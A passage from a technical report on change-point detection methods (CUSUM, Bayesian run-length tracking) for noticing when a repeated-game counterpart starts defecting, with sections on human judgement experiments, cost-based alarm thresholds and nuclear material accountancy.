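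The hazard also has a smaller effect that grows with time. Dividing by 1 − hazard raises the odds a little in every round, whatever the move. With a hazard of 1 in 100, this adds 0.01 a round to the logarithm of the odds. That is small compared with the 0.83 a round that a blatant switch supplies, but it speeds up detection of the subtle switch to 15%, which supplies 0.070 a round, by about a seventh. With a hazard of 1 in 10, it adds 0.105 a round, more than the moves themselves supply after the subtle switch. The CUSUM leaves this term out. Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, cite a result that under a geometric prior the CUSUM's average delay exceeds the best possible by a factor that depends on the hazard.

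Stopping when the posterior probability of a change reaches 95% may not keep premature alarms to 5% if the assumed hazard is wrong. Suppose a player assumes a hazard of 1 in 100 per round. The posterior probability will be at least 95% at every alarm, whatever the true hazard. If the assumption is correct, only about 2% of alarms are premature, because the last defection usually pushes the odds well past the threshold of 19 to 1. If counterparts switch once in 1,000 rounds, nearly one alarm in five comes before the switch. If this counterpart will never switch, every alarm is false, and the first arrives after roughly 4,000 rounds on average.

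Setting the hazard rate too low delays detection, as a high CUSUM threshold does. The rate is partly an assumption about the counterpart's character, so a player who bases it on a group's reputation for disloyalty will accuse the group's loyal members on weaker evidence than it would require against anyone else.

### Keeping track of many changes

Shiryaev's rule assumes one permanent change between two known defection rates. *Change, dependence, and discovery* notes that a threshold on the posterior probability is no longer optimal when those rates are unknown. Counterparts may also switch more than once.

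The simplest extension lets the counterpart switch back. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the update for a source that can flip between two known states with a fixed hazard. Before each new observation, the possibility of a flip moves the old belief towards even odds, and a higher hazard moves it further. With a hazard of 1 in 100, the odds carried into any round cannot exceed 99 to 1. In the running example, a player who is as sure as possible that the counterpart has turned against it needs to see seven cooperations in a row before it thinks the opposite more likely. Under Shiryaev's assumption that the change is permanent, the odds have no ceiling, so it could take a very long run of cooperation to undo a long run of defections.

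*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) also drops the assumption of two known states. Its method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. (This is unrelated to Page's average run length, which measures false alarms.) For each possible run length, the player keeps a probability and a small model of the counterpart fitted only to the moves in that run.

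Take a counterpart that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects three times. Let the hazard be 1 in 100, and let the player regard every defection rate as equally likely at the start of a run. A run with d defections in n rounds then predicts a defection next with probability (d + 1)/(n + 2). After round 10, the player gives 95.5% to an unbroken run since round 1 and 1% to a new run starting with the next move. The remaining 3.5% is spread over changes somewhere in between. When the counterpart defects in round 11, the player does the following:

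1. Predict. For each run length, find the probability it gave to the move just seen. The unbroken run gave 1/12, or 8.3%, and the brand-new run gave 1/2.
2. Grow. Multiply each run's old probability by its prediction and by the chance of no change, 0.99. The unbroken run gets 0.955 × 0.083 × 0.99 = 0.0788, and the new run gets 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.0050. Each is now one round longer.
3. Allow for a change. Multiply each run's old probability by its prediction and by the hazard, 0.01, and add the results together. The total, 0.0009, goes to a run length of zero, meaning that a new policy starts with the next move.
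4. Normalise. Everything adds up to 0.0907, which is the probability the whole model gave to a defection. Divide each figure by it. The unbroken run falls to 86.9%, and the run that began in round 11 rises to 5.5%.
5. Update the counts of defections and cooperations for each run, and average the runs' predictions to forecast the next move.

| After round | Move | Probability of no change since round 1 | Forecast chance of a defection next |
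|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | C | 95.5% | 9.1% |
| 11 | D | 86.9% | 19.8% |
| 12 | D | 66.8% | 35.7% |
| 13 | D | 39.7% | 54.8% |

The method gives a 60% chance of some change by round 13, while Shiryaev's rule gives 96% with the same hazard and the same three defections after a long cooperative spell. The method's figure is lower because Shiryaev's rule takes the 5% and 50% defection rates as known, whereas this player has only ten cooperations to go on, and those are also quite compatible with a counterpart that defects 15% or 20% of the time.

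### How to read a decision off the run length

Adams and MacKay's method produces a probability distribution, which the player still has to turn into a decision. The probability of a run length of zero can't serve as the alarm. With a constant hazard, step 3 takes the same 1% from every hypothesis, so that probability is exactly 1% after every move, however surprising the move.

The probability of short runs does vary, so a player could declare a change when the total probability of runs of, say, four rounds or fewer passes a threshold. In the example, this total is 53% after round 13. The most probable run length can also drop suddenly from a large number to a small one, though after round 13 the unbroken run is still slightly more probable (39.7%) than the three-round run (37.8%).

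The player can also choose the next move from the forecast without declaring a change. In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, Mellor and Shapiro (2013) extended this idea to a gambler who repeatedly picks among several options whose success rates jump without warning. Each round, their algorithm draws a run length at random according to its probability, draws success rates that fit the data from that run, and picks the option that looks best. An agent that thinks a change 30% likely therefore acts as though it had happened in about 30% of rounds. On two real data sets, clicks on news articles and currency prices, algorithms of this family did best among those compared.

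Unlike CUSUM, Bayesian detection gives a player in a repeated game a running model of the counterpart. The player does not need to guess the new defection rate in advance, and the same procedure detects changes for the better. After a switch, it discards the old record and learns the new policy without anyone having to restart the test. But it treats each policy as unrelated to the one before, so if the counterpart returns to an earlier policy, the player has to learn it again.

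The list of run lengths also grows as the record gets longer. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths at the tail of the distribution whose total probability is below a threshold such as one in 10,000. This keeps the average work per round roughly proportional to the expected run length.

The method has no equivalent of the CUSUM's guaranteed average run length. Its output is correct if the hazard and the prior over defection rates are correct, but if they aren't, nothing limits the false alarms. Adams and MacKay set the hazard by hand in their three demonstrations, using 1 in 250 for well-drilling measurements and for daily returns on the Dow Jones index, and 1 in 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mine disasters. Their plots show short run lengths lining up with visible jumps in the data, but they reported no false-alarm rates.

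### Learning the hazard from the record

One remedy is to estimate the hazard too. Mellor and Shapiro use a method that Robert Wilson, Matthew Nassar and Joshua Gold published in 2010. It tracks the run length and the number of changes together, and treats each round as a trial in which a change either did or didn't happen. A player who initially considers every hazard equally likely, and who has seen *a* changes in *t* rounds, assigns probability (*a* + 1)/(*t* + 2) to a change in the next round. The number of combinations of run length and change count grows with the square of the record's length, so Mellor and Shapiro kept only a fixed-size sample of them.

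When the hazard is learned, a longer record without a change lowers the probability of a switch after the same defections. After 98 rounds without a change, the estimated hazard is 1 in 100, and three straight defections bring the probability of a switch to about 96%. After 998 such rounds, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, and the same three defections bring the probability to 69%. Adams and MacKay's version can produce a similar effect without learning the hazard, because it allows the hazard to be any function of the run length.

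The estimate of the hazard is weak when changes are rare, which is when the hazard matters most. If a counterpart has not switched in 200 rounds, its true hazard could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 1.5% per round, since even at 1.5% there is a one in twenty chance of seeing no switch. Estimating a rate to within about a third takes around ten events. For a counterpart that switches once in 1,000 rounds, that means some 10,000 rounds and ten betrayals, which few relationships would survive. The changes are also inferred from noisy moves, which adds further error. Until enough data accumulates, the estimate depends mostly on the player's starting belief. A player with many counterparts can pool their records and learn the rate much faster, but it then judges each newcomer by the others.

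Learning the hazard also connects the Bayesian approach to the strictest guarantee in the previous section. If every hazard from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that the first change comes in round n is 1/(n(n + 1)). The gambler staked these same amounts to keep the chance of ever accusing a loyal counterpart below 5%. The Bayesian odds of a change after n rounds are n + 1 times the total in the gambler's accounts, because the player divides that total by the probability that no change has come yet, which is 1/(n + 1).

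At round 99 the Bayesian therefore needs 0.19 coins to reach a posterior probability of 95%, while the gambler waits for 20. The Bayesian accuses on about a hundredth of the evidence, the equivalent of two defections in a row. The gambler's extra evidence makes false accusations less likely for counterparts that never switch.

### How people judge that something has changed

Psychologists have measured how close people's intuitive estimates come to the result of this calculation. Earlier experiments had found that people sometimes react too slowly to evidence of a change and sometimes too readily. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, looked for the conditions that produce each error. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to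 an urn that held mostly blue ones. After each of ten draws, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and their pay depended on how accurate they were.

Participants could see the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the make-up of the urns on screen throughout. A blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to be drawn from the second urn as from the first. Participants therefore had all the inputs to Shiryaev's recursion, which Massey and Wu used as their benchmark.

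People generally reacted too little. A blue ball, which points to a change, should have raised the median judgement by 15.8 percentage points but raised it by only 8.4. A red ball should have lowered it by 2.8 points but barely changed it. People underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of conditions.

Massey and Wu focused more on the pattern across conditions. They argued that people attend to the signal and neglect the system that produced it. They fitted a model to estimate how strongly participants took the switch probability and the urns into account. Multiplying out their estimates gives the values participants acted on.

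| Quantity | True values | Values implied by the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch per draw | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 3.4%, 5.8%, 7.1%, 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5, 3, 9 | 2.1, 2.8, 5.5 |

The true hazards varied tenfold, but people's judgements reflected only about a threefold range. People treated stable systems as less stable than they were, and gave too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Practice helped mainly in the first few trials, and the bias lasted to the end. One objection is that random errors alone would produce some of this bias, because a person whose correct answer is near 100% can only err downwards. Massey and Wu designed a second experiment to exclude that explanation, and report the same neglect in all three of their studies.

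If the pattern carries over to repeated games, people will be too ready to believe that a steady partner might change, yet too slow to act on strong evidence of a change. The experiment did not test hazards below 2% or signals from another person, so applying its results to either is an extrapolation. It also made the task easier by telling participants the hazard, which players in a real game are not told.

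*A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) reprints a 2010 experiment by Nassar, Wilson, Gold and Benjamin Heasly in which participants had to work out the hazard for themselves. Twenty-eight people tried to predict the next number in a sequence of numbers between 0 and 300. The numbers were scattered around an average that jumped without warning on about 4% of trials. Their standard deviation around that average differed between four blocks of 200 trials, ranging from 5 to 35.

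After seeing each number, participants moved their prediction towards it by some fraction of the gap. This fraction, the learning rate, shows how relevant they thought the earlier numbers still were. If the average never changed, it would be best to weight every number equally, so the learning rate would fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After the average jumps, the old numbers no longer help predict the next one, so the rate should return to near 1. The rate behaves much like one divided by Adams and MacKay's run length.

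Participants did roughly this. Unexpectedly large errors raised their learning rates, which then fell slowly as similar numbers followed. A simplified version of the Bayesian method, which adjusts a single prediction instead of keeping the whole list of run lengths, reproduced the pattern.

But some people chased nearly every new number, while others largely ignored them. The model accounts for these differences by giving each person a different hazard, so that one person saw frequent changes in a sequence where another saw noise. A later experiment in the same thesis found that learning rates also shifted with arousal, which Nassar measured by pupil size. A manipulation that enlarged people's pupils but was unrelated to the task changed their learning rates too. So how much weight a person gives to a surprising move may depend partly on things unrelated to the counterpart.

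Researchers disagree about how much of the Bayesian method people use. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares models that detect change points with models that do not. In one model without change points, the observer keeps an average that gives more weight to recent events and shifts it towards 50%. Someone who judges another agent this way adapts at the same speed whether the last move was expected or surprising, and never concludes that the agent's behaviour has changed. Another candidate is a simplified run-length method that keeps only a few possible run lengths.

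Surprise is also an ambiguous cue. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a cannon. In one condition, the cannon's aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray ball landed anywhere on the circle. A stray ball was very surprising but did not help predict where the next one would land. In the other condition, the aim itself jumped, so an equally surprising ball was the best available predictor of the next. The brain's electrical response to the outcome was related to learning differently in the two conditions. Similarly, a first defection looks the same whether it is an accident, like a stray ball, or a switch in behaviour, like a jump in the aim.

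## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

The last two sections left open where to set the threshold. A guaranteed run length of 1,000 rounds and a posterior probability of 95% are conventions that don't follow from the mathematics. A player who can assign a loss to each kind of error can calculate the threshold instead.

### Pricing a false alarm against a late one

The calculation needs four numbers. F is the player's loss from one false alarm, and d is the player's loss in each round between a real switch and the alarm. The third, v, is the rate of switches per round, which plays the same role as the hazard rate in the Bayesian approach. The last, K, is the average evidence per round after a switch.

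A CUSUM with threshold h raises at most about e^(−h) false alarms a round, and these cost F·e^(−h) points a round on average. Switches come v times a round, and each goes unnoticed for about h/K rounds, which costs v·d·h/K. The player wants the threshold that makes the total smallest:

cost per round = F·e^(−h) + v·d·h/K

Raising h a little lowers the first term at a rate of F·e^(−h) and raises the second at a rate of v·d/K. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

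h = ln(F·K / (v·d))

In the running example, suppose the counterpart switches once in 500 rounds on average, so v = 1/500. After the switch, a player who still cooperates earns 1.5 points a round. A player who has noticed the switch and begun to defect earns 3, the average of 5 and 1, so d = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. K is 0.83, as before.

F, the loss from a false alarm, depends on what the player does when the alarm sounds. Suppose it defects for a fixed number of rounds, the counterpart defects back, and both then return to cooperation. In each of those rounds the player scores 1 point instead of 3, so it loses 2 points per round.

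| Response to an alarm | F | Threshold h | Guaranteed rounds between false alarms | Delay h/K | Probability of a switch at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds of mutual defection | 4 | 7.0 | 1,100 | 8.4 rounds | at least 69% |
| 20 rounds | 40 | 9.3 | 11,000 | 11.2 rounds | at least 96% |
| 1,000 rounds | 2,000 | 13.2 | 550,000 | 15.9 rounds | at least 99.9% |

A milder response justifies a quicker alarm. A player who sulks for two rounds can act when it is about two-thirds sure, while one who means to end the relationship should be almost certain. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of F, a response 500 times as damaging calls for less than twice the delay. The player still needs to match the threshold to the response. If it combined the harshest response with the lowest threshold, it could start a feud of 1,000 rounds about once in every 1,100 rounds of cooperation,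 and a loyal pair could spend nearly half their time feuding.

The last column comes from the Bayesian calculation, with v as the hazard. The odds of a switch are roughly v times the total in the gambler's accounts, and that total is at least e^h when the CUSUM raises its alarm. The odds are therefore at least about F·K/d, which does not depend on v. Two players with the same stakes should therefore act at the same level of confidence, even if one expects switches far less often.

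At the best threshold, a player loses v·d/K, or 0.0036 points a round, to false alarms, whatever the response. The player loses h times as many points to delay, where h is between 7 and 13. The total lost to false alarms is small only because the threshold makes them rare.

The formula rests on several approximations. The rate of false alarms is at most e^(−h), and a player who allowed for the gap between the guaranteed 1,000 rounds and the true 4,800 would set h about 1.6 lower and detect a switch roughly two rounds sooner. The delay h/K is a first-order approximation. The formula also treats both errors as rare, so that the player spends nearly all its time cooperating with a loyal counterpart, and it assumes that the response to a real switch stops the loss at once. Finally, the sum rises in discrete steps. Three defections in a row lift it from zero to 6.91, so a player using the first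 threshold in the table, 7.0, has to wait for a fourth.

Small errors in the threshold matter little, but setting it too low raises the total cost more than setting it too high by the same amount. For the mildest response, the best threshold gives a total cost of 0.029 points a round. Overestimating F tenfold makes h 2.30 too high and raises that cost by about 18%, while underestimating F tenfold makes h 2.30 too low and raises it by about 84%. A player unsure of its costs should therefore lean towards the higher threshold.

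F is also the hardest of the four numbers to know, because it depends on how the accused reacts. The table assumes that both sides resume cooperating on schedule. If cooperation is as hard to restore as Au and Nau found it, even two rounds of punishment may lead to a loss of far more than 4 points.

### Milder first steps

A player can use more than one response, with a low threshold for a response that gives up little payoff and a high threshold for one that gives up a lot.

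Suppose the player withholds cooperation whenever the sum is above 7.0, resumes when it drops back, and ends the relationship only at 13.2. After a real switch, the sum takes about 8.4 rounds to reach the first threshold and another 7.5 to reach the second. A player with only the second threshold would keep cooperating for those 7.5 rounds and lose about 11 points. The lower threshold causes occasional false alarms, but they are short, because the last defection can carry the sum at most 2.30 past the threshold and four cooperations in a row take off 2.57. Four rounds of mutual defection lose 8 points, and there is at most about one such alarm for every two real switches, so false alarms lose around 4 points per switch, compared with the 11 points saved.

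While the player is withholding cooperation, it has to score each of its counterpart's moves in light of its own previous move, as in the earlier tit-for-tat example. Otherwise it will mistake a loyal counterpart's replies for unprovoked defections and treat them as evidence for a harsher punishment.

Asking the counterpart loses the player fewer points than punishing it. If a question loses 0.4 points in time and goodwill, the formula gives a threshold of 4.7. The sum reaches this about 5.7 rounds after a switch, nearly three rounds sooner than it reaches the threshold for the mildest punishment in the table. The player can also add the answer's score to the sum, as with any move. If 90% of loyal counterparts would admit to an accident and apologise, but only 30% of those that had switched would, an apology scores ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10 and a refusal scores ln(0.7/0.1) = +1.95. After a real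 switch, the question adds 1.03 on average, slightly more than a round of watching.

These percentages are invented, and the method's weakness is that apologising is easy. If a counterpart that had switched would apologise just as readily as a loyal one, both answers would score zero. It would be better to make a request that only a loyal counterpart would want to meet. The player might ask the counterpart to make up for the loss by cooperating while the player defects once, and not retaliating afterwards. The counterpart would lose 3 points by doing so.

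A mild first step is worth taking only if it limits the damage or yields information. If the counterpart ignores a protest, the losses continue, and those rounds should count as delay. A mild response also deters less, which matters once the counterpart knows the rule.

### A hundred counterparts at once

An agent that deals with many others runs a separate test for each, so its false alarms add up. If each test produces e^(−h) false alarms a round, a hundred tests produce 100·e^(−h). To keep the overall rate the same as with one counterpart, the agent must raise every threshold by ln 100, or about 4.6. This adds about 5.5 rounds to the delay in detecting the switch to 50% defections, and about 66 rounds for the subtle switch to 15%, where K is only 0.070.

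Whether the player should raise the threshold depends on its costs. If every false alarm costs F and each counterpart switches as often as before, the formula gives each of the hundred the same threshold as it gave one, because the player will make a hundred times as many false accusations but will also have a hundred times as many real switches to catch. The higher threshold is right when only the total number of false alarms matters, for example when one person has to investigate every alarm, or when each counterpart switches less often. If the player expects one switch in 500 rounds among all hundred, then v is 1/50,000 for each, and the formula adds exactly ln 100 to the threshold.

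A player with many counterparts must also decide how to combine the evidence. In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) simulated a nuclear plant with 13 vessels and ran Page's test on each vessel and on the whole plant, giving 14 running sums. Because the readings were correlated, they used simulation to find thresholds that kept false alarms for the entire system to 5% a year. A test based on the highest sum detected a loss from one place more often than a test based on the average, but the average did better when the loss was spread over all 13 streams. By the same reasoning, the highest sum is better for detecting a lone defector, and the average is better for detecting a change that many counterparts make together.

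### Nuclear inspection as a detection problem

Nuclear safeguards inspections check whether a state is diverting material from civilian plants to weapons. Statisticians have studied this detection problem for decades. In the terms of this report, the plant's operator is the counterpart, diversion is the defection, and measurement error is the noise.

The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Inspectors cannot count plutonium in a liquid, so they draw up a material balance, in which they take the stock at the start of the period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and the stock at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if nothing had gone missing and every measurement were perfect, but in practice it never is, because measurements are inexact and some plutonium stays in the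 pipes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs the inspections. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. The glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which the operator removes that much in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which the operator removes small amounts that add up to it over the balance period. These correspond to the blatant and subtle switches in the running example.

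Burr and colleagues give the agency's statistical goal for a yearly decision as a 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The agency bases its goal for how quickly it should detect a loss on the conversion time, which is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The glossary lists this as 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel.

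The 2001 edition turned these into fixed deadlines. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists them as one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The 2022 glossary describes performance targets that the agency sets in its approach to each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

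Cochran objected that a one-month deadline is longer than the 7 to 10 days the agency estimates a state would need to make metal into bomb components. He thought this estimate reasonable because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argued that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state that has been caught.

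His objection shows where the cost formula stops applying. The formula assumes a fixed loss d for every round of delay, which suits a trading partner who cheats a little each round. In safeguards, most of the harm comes at once, when the state completes a weapon. An alarm the day before is much more useful than one the day after, so average delay is a poor guide, and the probability of detection before a deadline is a better one.

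The goal for false alarms makes sense only with a graded response. At 5% a year per plant, an agency watching 100 such plants would expect five false alarms a year, and it could not accuse a government of building a bomb each time. An alarm therefore has to start a check, beginning with the data. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, say that inspectors follow up before making any final statement, for example by looking for errors in how they acquired the data, but that no generally accepted procedure for this existed at the time.

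Large plants cannot meet the goals with a yearly balance. To be detected with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, a loss must be 3.3 times the standard deviation of the balance. Half of that factor, 1.65, keeps false alarms to 5%, and the other half raises the chance of detection to 95%. For an 8 kg loss, the standard deviation must therefore be at most 2.4 kg. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3% of that amount, or 24 kg. The smallest loss that meets the goals is then about 79 kg, or ten significant quantities. (Their paper gives 92 kg, but 3.3 × 24 is 79.) An 8 kg loss would set off the alarm 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no loss.

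### Whether more frequent balances help

The obvious remedy is to draw up a balance every week or two, known as near-real-time accountancy. A loss is then easier to detect, because it is compared with the measurement errors of a few days rather than a year, and the inspectors learn of it sooner.

In 1981 Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed that this can fail. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg set out the argument. Suppose the operator wants to take a total amount M and can split it among the periods in any way, and the inspector wants the highest detection probability it can guarantee against every split. The inspector's best test is to add up all the balances and test the total, which ignores the intermediate stocktakes.

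The stock at the end of one period is also the stock at the start of the next. It is subtracted in the first balance and added in the second, so it cancels in the total. From the extra stocktakes, the inspector can learn when material went missing but nothing more about how much. A test that uses the timing is better at detecting some patterns of loss and worse at detecting others, and an operator who knows the test will choose a pattern it detects poorly.

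A model plant processes 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 10 tonnes of plutonium, and draws up a balance every five working days. Testing the total over two periods detects a loss of 19.9 kg with 95% probability, however the operator splits the loss between them. Testing the two balances separately, after removing the error they share, detects it with 99.9% probability if the whole loss falls in the second period, but with 88% probability if the operator takes half in each.

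The choice matters far more over a longer record. Avenhaus and colleagues simulated 60 balances, or 300 working days, with no recalibration of the instruments and a total false-alarm probability of 5% for every test. The table compares two versions of Page's test. One uses the raw balances and behaves much like a test of the total. The other uses adjusted balances, which the inspector calculates by subtracting from each balance the value predicted from the earlier ones.

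| Pattern of loss | Total taken | Page's test on raw balances | Page's test on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bursts of six balances, the first at balance 30 | 50 kg | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| Steady loss from balance 21 to balance 60 | 50 kg | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| The pattern hardest to detect, close to a steady loss throughout | 50 kg | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| The same pattern | 500 kg | 94.4% | 26.4% |

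The adjusted test almost always detects a loss that starts after a period without losses, but it rarely detects one that has been going on since the first day. It uses earlier balances to correct for the steady imbalance produced by instruments that always read slightly high or low. A steady theft produces the same pattern, so the test corrects for that too. The raw test makes no such correction. It treats instrument bias as noise, with a standard deviation of 154 kg over the 60 balances, and so it detects only very large losses.

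In one simulation, the operator took 50 kg over the first 40 balances and then stopped. The adjusted test usually detected this, but only after the theft had ended, with an average alarm at about balance 50. The test had treated the balances during the theft as normal, so the change when the theft stopped triggered the alarm.

### Two Page's tests side by side

Barry Jones, of British Nuclear Fuels, disputed how much the worst case should count. Annibal (1990), in a thesis on accounting for nuclear material, reports Jones's finding that carefully designed frequent accounting is only marginally worse than the yearly balance against a protracted loss, and is likely to raise the alarm much earlier. Jones proposed running two Page's tests at once, one designed for abrupt losses and the other for protracted ones. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options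 for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, present this proposal as a response to Avenhaus and Jaech.

Inspectors write the test in a slightly different form from the one used so far. Let x be a balance divided by its standard deviation, after the adjustment for earlier balances, and suppose a loss would raise its average from 0 to m. With normally distributed errors the log-likelihood ratio is m(x − m/2). Dividing by m gives

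S = max(0, S + x − k)

where the allowance k is m/2 and the threshold becomes h/m. The allowance works like the break-even rate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the sum climbs on average only when the average loss per balance is above k. A large k therefore goes with a small threshold and suits abrupt losses, and a small k goes with a large threshold and suits protracted ones. Annibal gives values of about 3 and about 0.

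One test cannot do both jobs, as this example shows. Suppose inspectors draw up monthly balances and want at most one false alarm in 20 years, or 240 balances. Two tests split that allowance equally, so each has a threshold of h = ln 480 = 6.17.

- The abrupt test assumes a loss of three standard deviations in a month, so k is 1.5 and the threshold is 2.06.
- The protracted test assumes one standard deviation a month, so k is 0.5 and the threshold is 6.17.

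If the operator removes five standard deviations' worth in a single month, the abrupt test has about a 93% chance of raising the alarm that month, even if its sum was at zero. The protracted test's sum rises by only 4.5 on average, so that test usually misses the loss. If the operator instead removes one standard deviation's worth every month, the protracted test's sum rises by 0.5 a month and reaches its threshold in about a year. The abrupt test's sum tends to fall by 0.5 a month, so that test raises the alarm only if there is a chance run of high readings, and it takes more than three years on average to do so.

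Running the second test adds little delay. Splitting the false-alarm allowance between the two tests raises each threshold by ln 2, or 0.69, the same penalty as the gambler's for betting on two kinds of switch at once. In the worked case, this delays detection of the protracted loss by less than a month and a half.

An operator who steals slowly still gets away with more, taking about 12 standard deviations' worth by the time the protracted test raises its alarm, against five in the abrupt case. In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, Jones credits frequent accounting with a much higher probability of detecting abrupt losses, but for protracted losses he claims only "much greater control".

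Avenhaus and colleagues also recommended a pair of tests, but a different pair. They combined a test on the running total of the raw balances with a test on the adjusted balances. They warned against adding many more, because inspectors who ran every procedure that statisticians had proposed would lose control of the false-alarm rate.

### How long detection takes in simulation

Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, measured detection delays for reprocessing plants of several sizes. They simulated a balance every ten working days, or 20 a year. The operator diverted nothing during the first 20 balance periods, then took a fixed amount either in one period or in equal parts over the next 20. A single two-sided Page's test, which detects gains as well as losses, had a false-alarm rate of 5% over the whole run.

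| Plant | Total taken | Taken in one period | Taken over 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year | 25 kg | found within 3 weeks | – |
| 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year | 30 kg | – | found after 18 balances |
| 100 or 240 tonnes a year, with the same stock in process as the large plant | 15 kg | found after about 3 balances | found after about 15 balances |

In each case, "found" means detected with a probability of at least 95%. In the large plant, the smallest losses that the test could find within the year were 17 kg if abrupt and 28 kg if protracted. With a single yearly balance, the smallest loss it could find was more than 350 kg. Frequent balances therefore improved sensitivity by a factor of 10 to 20.

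These are large gains, but they fall short of the agency's goals for a plant of that size. The operator who takes 30 kg over the year removes 1.5 kg in each period and has a significant quantity by the sixth balance, but the test reaches the 95% level 12 balances later. An abrupt loss of 25 kg, three times a significant quantity, takes up to three weeks to find, which is the longest time given in the glossary for turning plutonium compounds into bomb components. Reducing the error in measuring the incoming fuel from 1% to 0.5% cut the detectable amounts to 11 kg taken abruptly and 18 kg taken slowly. In a plant a tenth the size, with a tenth of the stock, the test could detect 1.7 kg taken abruptly and 2.8 kg taken slowly.

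Much here depends on the first year being clean. Gupta and colleagues call this the only important condition and argue that it usually holds, because the agency had reported no sign of diversion in any year since 1977. They suggest that when the agency clears a plant at the end of a year, inspectors can treat that year's data as clean. This is weakest against the operator Avenhaus and Jaech had in mind, who has taken a little material in every period since the plant opened. Such an operator would pass the yearly test, and the thefts would become part of the baseline.

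Gupta and colleagues also point out that Page's test may be less sensitive when an operator removes plutonium in one period and returns a smaller amount in the next. They advise the agency to apply several tests to the same data, which is sound only if the inspectors divide one false-alarm allowance among the tests.

Burr and colleagues use simulations to compare Page's test with the yearly balance at about the same rate of false alarms, one in 20 years. They express losses in standard deviations of the yearly balance.

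| Loss | Yearly balance | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 standard deviations in one month | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65 standard deviations in one month | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3 standard deviations spread over months 7 to 18 | 75% | 79% |

The last row shows a weakness of any test run on fixed dates. If an operator splits a loss evenly between two years, each yearly balance covers only half of it. Each balance then has an even chance of missing its half, and both miss with a probability of one in four. Page's test has no fixed dates to exploit. When Burr and colleagues ran it continuously alongside a yearly test, with the same total allowance for false alarms, the probability of detecting the split loss rose to 88%.

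A test that always added up the latest 12 months detected the straddled loss 95% of the time, but it had the advantage that its window exactly matched the length of the theft. Burr and colleagues still preferred Page's test, because a real inspector doesn't know how long a diversion will last or whether it will be continuous.

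## Learning drift and the choice of baseline

As long as nobody removes plutonium from a plant, its material balances keep much the same distribution, which gives inspectors a fairly stable record. A learning agent's behaviour changes from month to month in response to what has happened, so a test that treats last month's behaviour as normal will eventually raise an alarm. The player has to decide which past behaviour to use as the baseline and how far the counterpart may move from it.

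### How a learner sets off the alarm

Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights, is one of the simplest learning rules. The learner keeps a weight for each action and, after every round, multiplies each weight by e^(η × payoff). The payoff is what that action earned or would have earned, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the step size η sets the speed of learning. The learner then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), the version with a constant step size corresponds to natural policy gradient, a method for training reinforcement-learning agents.

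Suppose the counterpart learns this way with η = 0.05, starts out defecting in 5% of rounds, and faces a player who always cooperates. Defection earns it 5 points and cooperation 3, a gap of 0.4 after dividing the payoffs by 5, so each round multiplies its odds of defecting by e^0.02. Its defection rate reaches 9% by round 33, 15% by round 61, 22% by round 83 and 50% by round 148, although it applies the same learning rule in every round.

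How a CUSUM responds depends on its break-even rate, the defection rate above which the sum climbs on average. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) gives the average climb per round as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual behaviour from the assumed baseline, minus its divergence from the assumed alternative. The sum therefore climbs when the counterpart's behaviour is closer to the alternative than to the baseline, even if it matches neither. The break-even rate is 21.8%, as given earlier, for the CUSUM designed for a switch to 50%, but only 9.2% for one designed for a switch to 15%.

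| Counterpart's actual defection rate | Average change per round, CUSUM for 50% | Average change per round, CUSUM for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.35 | +0.01 |
| 15% | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| 25% | +0.09 | +0.19 |
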